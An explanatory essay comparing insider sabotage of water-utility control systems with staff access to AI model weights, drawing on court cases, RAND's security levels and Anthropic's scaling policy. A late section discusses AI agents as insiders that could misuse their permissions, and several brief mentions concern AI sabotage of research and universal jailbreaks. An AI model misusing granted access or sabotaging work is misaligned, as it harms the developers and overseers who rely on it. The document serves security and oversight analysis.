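# Insider misuse of water-utility control systems and what it implies for staff access to AI model weights

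## How water plants are controlled and how model weights are stored

Water utilities give operators, technicians and contractors access to the computers that run pumps, valves and chemical dosing. A small number of these people, current and former, have used that access to stop, alter or sabotage treatment. Companies that build large AI models also give some staff access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company. In both industries the danger comes from insiders, people who can harm an organisation through access or knowledge it gave them. Neither industry can operate if nobody has this access. How much AI developers can learn from the water record depends on how similar the two kinds of access are.

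### From the operator's screen to the pump

A plant's control system, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), consists of the computers and software that monitor and operate its equipment. Suppose an operator wants slightly more chlorine in the water leaving the plant. The operator logs in at a screen that shows the plant as a diagram with live readings, selects the chlorine pump and types a new target, say 1.8 milligrams per litre instead of 1.5. The control software checks that the login has permission to change this value and that the number is within any limits an engineer has set. It then sends the target across the plant's network to a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer wired to the equipment.

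The controller runs a short program many times a second. Each time, it reads the flow meter and the chlorine sensor, calculates how fast the pump should turn and adjusts the signal to the motor. Some minutes later, a sensor downstream registers the extra chlorine, and the new reading appears on the operator's screen. If the reading crosses a stored threshold, the software sounds an alarm in the control room or texts whoever is on call.

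The software in this sequence can check only that a login is valid and that a number is in range, not why someone wants the change. Many older industrial protocols do not include proof of who sent a command, so a person connected to the plant network may be able to send commands to the controller directly. Someone with engineering permissions can also change the alarm thresholds.

The last link is mechanical, however, and a pump can deliver only so much chemical in an hour. *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Security Agency, recommends that utilities use such limits deliberately. Pump size, valve gearing and pressure switches can keep an intruder who controls a sodium hydroxide pump from raising the water's pH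 to a dangerous level. Staff can often run a plant by hand as well. When ransomware reached the control computer of a wastewater facility in Maine in July 2021, staff ran the treatment system manually, with more frequent rounds, until they restored the computer.

### Remote access at small utilities

A small utility may have a handful of employees and wells, tanks and pumping stations spread over many miles. Somebody has to respond to a low-tank alarm at two in the morning, and driving to the plant each time is slow and expensive. Remote-access software is a cheaper option. It shows the plant's control screen on the operator's laptop or phone at home and sends the operator's clicks and keystrokes back. Outside contractors use the same kind of connection to maintain the control system.

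How well utilities secure these connections depends partly on money. CISA described water utilities as unevenly resourced municipal systems that tend to spend on pipes before computers, which helps explain why many run outdated software and control devices. The agency also said that the growth of remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic had probably made weaknesses in remote access more common.

Remote access removes the need to be in the building. At the plant, a person who means harm has to pass a gate and perhaps a colleague. Over a remote connection, that person needs only a password, which works from any distance and at any hour until somebody cancels it. Leftover access, meaning access that still works after a person's job or contract has ended, is therefore far more dangerous than an unreturned key. The advisory lists two threats that recent intrusions at water facilities had brought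 to light: ransomware, and current or former employees whose credentials should no longer work.

### Model weights and their copies

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, using enormous amounts of text, until the model predicts that text well. The developer then has the trained model as a set of files.

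The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. Parameters commonly take two bytes each, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. Engineers often compress a model to one byte per parameter for everyday use, which halves the figure. Developers of leading closed models seldom disclose parameter counts, but RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. An engineer could memorise a model's architecture but not its weights, which would have to be copied. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive and take about four and a half hours to send over a network connection of one gigabit per second. RAND considers the size of the weights an advantage for defenders, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block than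 a small one.

Copies of a model's weights accumulate in several places. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use of a model, the public service that customers use over the internet, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. During training, the software periodically saves a checkpoint so that the run can resume after a hardware failure. A checkpoint usually includes the training program's working data as well as the weights, so it can be several times larger than the finished model. The inference servers, which answer users' requests, need the weights in their chips' memory, so a popular model exists in many copies at once. These servers are often in a cloud partner's data centre, where the partner's own technicians and administrators look after the hardware.

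Research clusters hold model versions that the public never sees. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several, including models without safeguards for testing, models deliberately trained to misbehave for study, and permissive models for vetted cybersecurity specialists. A thief might prefer some of these to the product on sale. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) also mentioned copies on researchers' laptops. However, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on the strictest level of protection, expected developers to confine weights increasingly to data centres.

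Only some jobs require privileged access to these files, meaning permission to read, change or copy what ordinary staff cannot. Engineers who run training have to save and reload checkpoints. Researchers who fine-tune a model, training it further for a purpose, change its weights, and those who study its internal workings may need to read them. Deployment engineers compress the files and move them to servers. Administrators of storage and login systems can often grant access to weight files, though they may never open one themselves. Most other employees need only send the model text and read its answers, and RAND likewise judged that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the whole set. Water operators, by contrast, have to change the dose as part of their job.

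### Why a stolen copy is valuable

Someone who has a copy of the weights doesn't have to pay to train the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million in computing costs alone to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a trained model costs far less. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief also needs the model's architecture, but more people know it, and it may be possible to infer it from the structure of the weights.

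If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's loss of control matters more for public safety than the lost investment. A company can monitor how customers use its service, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy running on someone else's machines. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the safety measures away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a thief does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to deploy models safely. Copying the weights leaves the original files in place, so nothing goes missing, whereas a stopped pump sets off an alarm and an operator can restart it.

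People who work on AI security treat the threat as serious. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and related fields to rank possible work on AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, as the paper discloses.

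This applies only to models whose weights are not public. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing, which is why RAND leaves published models out of its analysis. Closed models are also more capable on average, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and this makes them more attractive targets.

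*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques behind a model, which developers also keep secret. It finds them much harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Even if a company gathered its weights on a few secured servers and controlled access to them perfectly, insiders could still leak the techniques they know.

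### RAND's security levels

RAND based its 2024 framework on published evidence and interviews with 32 people, including national security officials, security specialists, staff of AI companies and two experts on insider threats. The framework lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and the bribery or extortion of employees. RAND included a route if its researchers found a real attack that had used it, or if enough experts vouched for it.

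The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker targeting an average technology company. These estimates informed five security levels. Each level is a set of defences that should stop the matching class of attacker and every weaker one.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
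| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to account for insiders. The threat model for SL2 excludes them, though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore fully meet the SL2 benchmark and still have little to stop one of its own engineers from stealing model weights. The experts disagreed on many points, particularly about the higher levels, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that guarding against them deserves significant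 effort.

RAND placed employees and crime syndicates in one class because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledged that the measures only partly overlap. It described the levels as a starting point for security teams, not a compliance standard, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the top level. Later work, including the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), builds on the scale.

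### Where leading developers stand

The *Financial Times* reported the newest estimates on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same range, but Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the security of both companies, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper's sources characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal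 systems.

Earlier estimates are roughly similar. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate because the companies do not publish the information. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at broadly SL3 and notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures closer to SL4, such as limiting which programs may run.

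These ratings are only indirect evidence about staff access, because SL3 covers both crime syndicates and employees and none of the estimates scores the two separately. A developer could come close to SL3 with strong defences against hackers but weaker ones against its own engineers. Anthropic's descriptions of its own safeguards are more specific. In May 2025 it presented its new security measures as protection for weights against non-state attackers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that in its 2026 risk reports the company claims protection against unsophisticated insiders but not against sophisticated ones. According to Faisal, Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders out of scope in its August report, and said that its security for its more capable models was not good enough and that no other leading developer met the bar either.

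## Who counts as an insider

Anthropic sorts insiders by how much access they have. Official usage in the water industry is much broader. In July 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) answered a question from the Environmental Protection Agency about insider threats to water systems. DHS's answer, *Insider Threats Pose Significant Threat to Water and Wastewater Systems*, defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to use authorised access, or a special understanding of an organisation, to harm it. The harm can come from malicious, complacent or unintentional acts. The definition covers an operator who shuts off the chlorine out of spite, and one who tapes a password to the control screen or types the wrong number.

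This broad definition suits DHS's purpose, which was to advise utilities on what to guard against. A limit on a chlorine pump, for example, works whatever the reason for the bad command. The definition is less suited to counting how often trusted people turn on an employer. DHS described the number of reported incidents as low, so a few misclassified cases could noticeably change the count. A case can help show whether someone the organisation trusted chose to abuse that trust, and whether the organisation left access open that it should have closed. Some cases are good evidence on one of these questions and none on the other.

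### Five kinds of person

DHS does not define "insider" itself, but it counts former employees as insiders if their credentials still work. The phrase "authorised access" describes them awkwardly, since their authorisation ended with the job. "Special understanding" also covers them, because they still know details such as where the alarms are. A workable test is whether the organisation gave the person the access or knowledge that made the harm possible.

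| Who acts | What the organisation gave that person | Insider? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with live access | A working login or keys, and knowledge of the system | Yes |
| Former employee with leftover access | Access it should have cancelled, and the same knowledge | Yes |
| Contractor or supplier | Access or technical knowledge, often through another company | Yes, to the organisation that gave it |
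| Outsider using a former employee's login | Nothing, since it issued the login to someone else | No |
| Impostor | Nothing | No |

The Massachusetts case involved a current employee and the Kansas case a former one. Some people fit two categories. At Maroochy in Australia and Discovery Bay in California, prosecutors charged people who had left a contractor, not the utility. This is awkward for a utility because the contractor learns of a resignation first and may not pass the news on.

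An outsider using someone else's login is hard to distinguish from the login's owner, because both appear in the plant's software as the same valid account. Investigators may need months to establish who used the account, and they do not always publish their findings.

### Oldsmar: an employee's mistake

In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that an intruder had got into the control system of the city's water plant. More than two years later, Security Boulevard's *Insider Indicted for Attempting to Sabotage California Water Plant* (2023) still described an attacker who had entered through TeamViewer, a remote-access program.

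By then Al Braithwaite, a former Oldsmar city manager, had given a different account, in which an employee clicked the wrong buttons and then told his supervisors. He called it a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, and said that law enforcement and the media had seized on the idea of a cyberattack. According to Industrial Cyber's *Former water contractor employee tampers with water treatment systems*, he also said that a four-month FBI investigation had concluded it was employee error. DHS repeated the employee-error account in 2025, but cited industry reporting rather than the FBI. This account is more credible than the original story, but the public evidence for it is mostly second-hand.

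DHS lists Oldsmar as an example of unintentional insider risk, which fits its definition, but the case does not belong in a record of insider misuse. Nobody chose to do harm, and the operator corrected the mistake before it affected operations. If such mistakes counted, almost every plant would have a record of insider misuse, and the total would mainly measure how conscientiously utilities report errors. Oldsmar is more useful as a warning that first reports of any incident can be wrong, including those that blame an insider.

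Accidents matter more with model weights than with water controls. The Oldsmar operator could undo the change, but an engineer who mistakenly put weights on a public server could not delete the copies strangers had made. So an AI developer has good reason to adopt DHS's wide definition when it designs its controls, even though accidents don't show how often staff steal.

### The Bay Area login

On 15 January 2021, someone reportedly used a former employee's TeamViewer credentials to enter the network of a water treatment plant in the San Francisco Bay Area and delete programs used to treat drinking water. NBC News first reported the intrusion that June, citing a confidential report by the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which works with DHS and the FBI. SiliconANGLE's *Hacker allegedly tried to poison San Francisco Bay Area water supply* (2021) says the plant discovered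 the intrusion the next day and began changing passwords and reinstalling the programs. Fox Business' *Hacker attempted to taint San Francisco drinking water*, which also drew on NBC, reported no failures as a result.

The two headlines overstate the evidence. Michael Sena, the centre's executive director, confirmed the breach but told the San Francisco Chronicle (*Hacker accessed Bay Area water treatment computer system*, 2021) that nobody had tried to poison the water. He said the amount of chemicals needed to hurt people would be "astronomical". He declined to say where the breach had happened or who was responsible.

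Without the intruder's name, outsiders cannot tell whether the former employee logged in again or a stranger obtained the password. If it was the former employee, the case would be ordinary insider misuse. If it was a stranger, it would be an outside attack that worked because the plant had left an old account open. DHS's definition counts complacent acts, so the insider would then be whoever neglected to close the account. Either way, the case is an example of leftover access, but it should not be counted as staff disloyalty until officials identify the intruder.

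The incident may also already be in the record. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that, in the same month, a contractor's former technician remotely uninstalled software at the Discovery Bay plant, on the eastern edge of the same region. Security Boulevard describes a shared TeamViewer password at that plant. The resemblance does not prove that these are the same event, but listing them separately risks counting one event twice.

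### The 2024 impostor and the meter engineer

In August 2024, someone posing as a state government employee cut a padlock at a water treatment facility in California, tampered with the chlorine pumping system and tried to enter the chlorine and fluoride sheds. According to DHS, the intruder left promptly when challenged to show identification. DHS's assessment of insider threats cites the episode as a reason to train staff to question strangers.

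The advice is sound, but the impostor was not an insider. No organisation had given this person a key, a login or any knowledge of the plant, so the case is not evidence of how far utilities can trust their staff. An impostor who got a job under a false name would be an insider from the first day, because the employer would have issued them real access.

Adam Flanagan's case is more central to the subject. Flanagan was a radio frequency engineer at a company that made remote meter readers, which collect signals from individual water meters and process them for billing. After the company dismissed him, he used what he knew about the readers to disable them over the internet. Water authorities in the eastern United States had to send people to read meters by hand, and his former employer spent a long time on a forensic investigation.

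According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bala Cynwyd Man Sentenced to Prison for Hacking Computers of Public Utilities* (2017), Flanagan pleaded guilty to two counts of gaining unauthorised access to a protected computer and recklessly causing damage. In June 2017 a federal judge sentenced him to 12 months and one day in prison, after applying an enhancement for interfering with computers used to maintain or operate critical infrastructure.

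Despite that label, the readers did not run pumps or dose chemicals, and nobody's water changed. Flanagan's is therefore a proven case of a former insider who attacked systems he had worked with, but it should not be counted as an attack on water treatment. His case also shows why the table uses the words "to the organisation that gave it" when describing an insider. Flanagan got his knowledge from the manufacturer, but much of the harm fell on utilities that had never employed him. Those utilities would not have stopped him by collecting keys and closing accounts when their own staff left, however carefully they did so.

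### Anthropic's two categories

Anthropic defined two categories of insider risk in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. That version took effect in May 2025. "Basic insider risk" comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated insider risk" comes from an insider who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

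"Sophisticated" is misleading because the definition is based on permissions, not skill. A new engineer who can request an afternoon's access to a training server counts as sophisticated, while a brilliant programmer in sales is classed as basic. A former employee who still has access to the weight systems would presumably count as sophisticated too.

Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, the protections it was then introducing for its most capable models, did not cover sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders (those a government has recruited or coerced). Anthropic said its earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

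The company gave two reasons. First, its scenarios for chemical and biological weapons involved many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than through theft, so the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. Second, its scenarios for automated AI research mostly concerned sabotage by AI systems and did not depend on stolen weights.

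The first reason is weaker than it looks. A single thief who published the weights would also put an unguarded model in many hands, so the argument depends on how unlikely such a theft is. The small number of people with access doesn't show that it is unlikely, since a small water utility also gives only a handful of people control of its plant. The exclusion also affects the comparison with water utilities, because an operator who sabotages treatment with a working login corresponds to a sophisticated insider at Anthropic, the kind the company did not promise to guard against.

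Such people still face some controls. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights and to grant temporary access only with a stated justification and an employee's approval. The company declined to claim that its measures would stop such people.

Critics also disputed which people outside the company the exclusion covers. Cloud partners' staff can physically reach some of the servers that hold the weights. In the 2025 text, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded insiders with access to systems that process weights. If "insider" means only Anthropic's own staff, a cloud technician who stole weights for the cloud company would be a corporate spy, and the promise would cover the theft. If it means anyone with access to the machines, the promise would not cover it. Critics preferred the first reading but doubted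 that Anthropic could provide the protection it implies. Others replied that staff who can enter a server room can't necessarily read the data, because cloud companies can design machines that lock out their own operators. The disagreement resembles the puzzle over Flanagan, who was an insider to the manufacturer but not to the utilities.

### What the current policy promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer defines the two kinds of insider. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December. In the main text, the company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, and the changelog repeats the 2025 exclusion and the reasons for it. This suggests that the old boundary still applies, as do the company's 2026 risk reports, in which it claims protection only against unsophisticated insiders.

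The policy's strictest language on insiders is in its recommendations for the whole industry. These apply once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require internal controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendation covers misuse of internal tools and unauthorised changes to a model as well as weight theft.

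Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. At the same threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders. In October 2026, it set a target date of 1 January 2027 for moving towards such a system. Monitoring could form part of the argument that Anthropic recommends, but a plan to monitor privileged staff is a weaker commitment than a case that they could not do serious harm.

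The threshold may be close. In the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate the work of top research teams, or at least speed it up dramatically. The Swedish site Techkoll, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in November that the company had activated part of the policy (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026).

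The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends has drawn criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the recommendation on insiders but argued that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. He did not expect the framework to make that happen. GovAI was more favourable overall in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. But it noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

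Zvi's objection seems stronger for insider controls than for most of the policy. A company that pauses training on its own may fall behind, but one that restricts its engineers' access to weights benefits whatever its rivals do. The restrictions slow research, so competition still matters, though less than for a pause.

### AI agents with staff permissions

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, propose that the US government treat AI models in sensitive settings as insiders. They reduce insider risk to authorised access combined with actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks using its own accounts and tools, can meet both conditions. Most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency's insider programme may overlook an agent that has the same permissions as a cleared employee.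 Under the proposal, agencies would test models adversarially in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and withdraw their permissions when they misbehave. Anthropic's monitoring plan already covers insiders "both human and AI". Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling human and AI insider risks "functionally indistinguishable". Much of their evidence comes from controlled tests, which they acknowledge do not necessarily predict behaviour in use. A developer can also put an agent through the same temptation a thousand times before granting it access, which no employer can do with an engineer. Limiting what an account can do helps against both risks. The water cases often involve disgruntled people, as DHS observes, and they offer little guidance on how often an AI agent would misuse its access.

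## What insiders at water utilities did

In four cases that reached court, someone used access or knowledge from their work to interfere with a water or sewerage system. A Queensland jury convicted one man and three Americans pleaded guilty, so the central act in each case is well established. The motives and some details, such as who silenced an alarm in Massachusetts, are less certain.

### Maroochy Shire, Australia, 2000

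The sewers of Maroochy Shire, a rural district north of Brisbane, carried about 35 million litres a day and had 142 pumping stations. At each station, a small computer started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms and exchanged messages with a central computer by two-way radio. Hunter Watertech, a private contractor, installed this system, and Vitek Boden supervised the company's work on site for about two years.

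Abrams and Weiss reconstructed what followed, largely from court records, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Boden resigned from Hunter Watertech in December 1999, after relations with the company had soured. He asked the council for a job at about the same time and again in January 2000, when it turned him down. According to Abrams and Weiss, he then decided to get even with both the company and the council.

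Boden drove around the district and sent commands by radio, for which he did not need a login. In his car he had a station computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech, a two-way radio tuned to the council's frequencies, and a laptop with the program that the contractor's engineers used to change station settings. Each station identified itself on the network by a number. Boden could give his station computer the number of a real station, and the central computer then treated his messages as that station's.

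Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations dropped out of contact. The council and its contractor, Hunter Watertech, first suspected the new installation. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked the system, but the settings kept changing. Its engineers could see little of what was happening because the system kept no log of messages. In early February, the contractor added a program to record all radio traffic, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

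Yager, a Hunter Watertech employee, used the recordings to trace the corrupting messages, which seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there, found the station working properly with no sign of tampering, and concluded that another device was using its number. He renumbered the real station as 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March the false station appeared again. Yager exchanged messages with it and blocked it for a while, but then his own computer briefly lost access to the network, and the intruder switched to number 1.

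Hunter Watertech now knew that a person was responsible but could not keep that person out. The central computer lost proper control of the stations, and the council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but they could not keep up. On 26 March, according to Idaho National Laboratory's timeline, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed. It ran along more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. Abrams and Weiss add that it reached parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds, and quote an environmental official who said marine life died and the creek turned black.

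The intrusions stopped four weeks later. On the evening of 23 April, someone using the number of station 4 disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. Police, who already had Boden under surveillance, stopped his car at about ten o'clock. They found the station computer, set to number 4, and the laptop, the radio and the cables to connect them. Abrams and Weiss describe the surveillance in their detailed account, which is more convincing than their opening summary, where they write that a policeman caught Boden by coincidence over a traffic violation.

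Estimates of how often Boden intruded depend on what one counts. Abrams and Weiss report at least 46 intrusions between 28 February and 23 April. A police computer expert testified that the program on the laptop had run at least 31 times between 7 and 19 April. The guilty verdicts covered acts from about 28 February, but Idaho National Laboratory dates the first intrusions to late January, so some of the earliest faults may have been ordinary problems with a new system.

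At his trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to identical messages sent from three addresses on the same day, only one of which the prosecution attributed to him. Two engineers who had worked on the system for Hunter Watertech replied that the other messages came from people trying to repair the damage. Because the network identified devices and not people, the prosecution needed other evidence to prove who had sent each message. Serial numbers tied the station computer and the radio to Hunter Watertech, and the laptop's startup and shutdown times matched the attacks that Yager had logged.

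Queensland Judgments, an online record of the state's court decisions, lists guilty verdicts against Boden on 30 counts, of which 27 were for using a restricted computer without consent, two for stealing and one for causing serious environmental harm. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison and, according to Abrams and Weiss, ordered him to repay the council for the clean-up. In May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence unchanged, so Abrams and Weiss are only partly right when they say in their timeline that his appeal failed. The High Court refused in June 2003 to hear a further appeal.

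The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000. Faults returned to their normal level only in October, six months after the arrest. Little is known about what the council changed, apart from the recording of radio traffic. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the council's water and sewage systems at the time, later recommended that such systems record every command and device access, and that operators encrypt traffic where appropriate.

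Neither organisation had a written policy on computer security when the attacks began, and Abrams and Weiss found no sign that the two organisations' contract covered it. They matched each of Boden's malicious acts to a safeguard in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls that might have prevented or limited it, but conceded that someone as determined and knowledgeable as Boden might have defeated those safeguards.

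### Ellsworth County, Kansas, 2019

Unlike Boden, who had to assemble equipment, Wyatt Travnichek needed only a phone and two passwords he already knew. He worked for the Post Rock Rural Water District in central Kansas from January 2018 until he resigned in January 2019. The district served more than 1,500 retail customers and ten wholesale customers across eight counties. According to *United States of America v. Wyatt Travnichek* (2021), the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, his job included occasionally logging in remotely to monitor the plant after hours.

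Post Rock's staff did this through GoToMyPC, a commercial remote-access service. They shared a GoToMyPC account and a passcode for the control software. Nobody changed either after Travnichek left, according to *Insider Threat* (2021), a notice from WaterISAC, an organisation through which water utilities share security information.

On the evening of 27 March 2019, someone used these credentials to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters. An operator monitoring the plant found that it had stopped and that his own remote access no longer worked, KSHB reported in *Man pleads guilty to shutting down rural Kansas water system*. He drove to the plant and found that the filter was off and that someone had changed other controls.

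A login to a shared account shows only that somebody had the password. Investigators identified Travnichek through records showing that his phone had connected to the plant, and they established that he had the phone with him at the time. He told them he had been drunk and remembered nothing about that night. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the Kansas case lists dozens of traces that the intrusion could have left, but concludes that a valid shared login would probably not have looked suspicious.

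A grand jury indicted Travnichek on 31 March 2021, two years after the shutdown. It charged him with tampering with a public water system, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with recklessly damaging a protected computer, which carries up to five. The tampering charge requires intent to harm a "person", which in law includes organisations, and the indictment alleged that he intended to harm the water district. It did not allege that he intended to harm the people who drank the water.

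He pleaded guilty to both counts in October 2021. The plea is hard to reconcile with his statement that he remembered nothing, and his reasons remain unknown. In the plea agreement, both sides recommended 12 months and one day in prison, according to *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Kansas, 2021). The judge was free to reject that recommendation, so the actual sentence may have differed.

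An FBI official said that Travnichek's actions had directly put the public in harm's way, while a customer service specialist at the utility said that the shutdown had no impact on customers' drinking water, as Idaho National Laboratory reported. Both statements can be true. A plant that stops completely sends out no badly treated water, and customers can usually draw on storage tanks for a while. A long shutdown would have been more serious, as would a restart by someone who did not notice the missing filter. Nobody has published how long the plant was down.

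### Discovery Bay, California, 2021

From July 2016, Rambler Gallo was the instrumentation and control technician for a Massachusetts company that operated the treatment plant in Discovery Bay, a town of 15,000 people. He looked after the plant's instruments and the computers that ran its equipment, so he knew the control system better than an ordinary operator would need to.

In *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility* (2023), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleged that Gallo, while still in the job, installed software on his own computer and on his employer's internal network that would let him back into the plant's network from outside. He has since admitted this in a plea agreement, as St. Clair (2024) reported in *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced*.

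It is unclear whether the company knew about the software. If it did, it should have closed the remote connection when Gallo resigned. If it did not, closing his known accounts might have made no difference. A technician who maintains control computers may have good reasons to connect from home, so the installation alone does not show that he was already planning an attack.

In January 2021, after resigning, Gallo connected to the plant's network and sent a command to uninstall its central software, which monitored water pressure, filtration and chemical levels. Prosecutors also alleged that he turned off the servers that ran it. Other employees discovered the loss a day later, according to the news report *Man gets home confinement for cyber attack on East Bay water treatment*.

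The same report dates Gallo's resignation to 25 November 2020 and the attack to roughly five weeks later. Prosecutors say he was employed until December, which would make sense if he gave notice in November. The attack might have been the same event as the intrusion at an unnamed Bay Area plant on 15 January 2021. Staff noticed the loss the next day in both cases, but five weeks after 25 November is about New Year, two weeks before that intrusion. The dates make two separate events somewhat more likely, but "roughly five weeks" is too imprecise to be sure.

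Prosecutors called the result a potential threat to the health and safety of the community's water supply but did not claim that anyone had received unsafe water. Losing the central software does not necessarily stop treatment, because the controllers next to the pumps can often keep running their own programs. But staff may lose the readings and alarms that would warn them of other problems, and for up to a day the plant's operators at Discovery Bay may have had much less warning than they thought.

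The charge, a single count of sending a command to damage a protected computer, carried up to ten years in prison. In May 2024 a federal judge sentenced Gallo to six months of home confinement and three years of probation. He also had to forfeit his computer and pay $44,250 in restitution. According to prosecutors quoted by St. Clair, Gallo had planned his actions "to be as disruptive as possible". None of the accounts of the case gives a motive.

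### Stoughton, Massachusetts, 2022

Robert J. Bullock Sr. was the only one of the four who still had his job. He worked for the water department in Stoughton, a town south of Boston. On the evening of 29 November 2022, he went into one of its pumping stations and turned off the pump that adds chlorine to the drinking water. Chlorine kills germs that earlier treatment missed and protects the water in the pipes. Insufficiently disinfected water then entered the town's supply, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Sentenced for Tampering With Drinking Water*, 2025).

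Accounts differ about what happened to the station's alarm. DHS states that Bullock disabled an alarm that would have alerted other employees to low chlorine. According to CBS News, the town manager, Thomas Calter, wrote in a letter to residents that someone had apparently disabled an alarm that sounds when the chlorine pump shuts off. Boston 25 News' *Former Stoughton town worker charged with tampering with town water supply* reports that Bullock allegedly did not set an alarm.

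Disabling a working alarm is an attempt to delay discovery, while failing to set one may only be neglect. When prosecutors announced Bullock's sentence, they mentioned the chlorine pump but not an alarm. His guilty plea therefore establishes that he stopped the chlorine, but the claim that he also silenced the alarm rests on DHS's summary and press reports.

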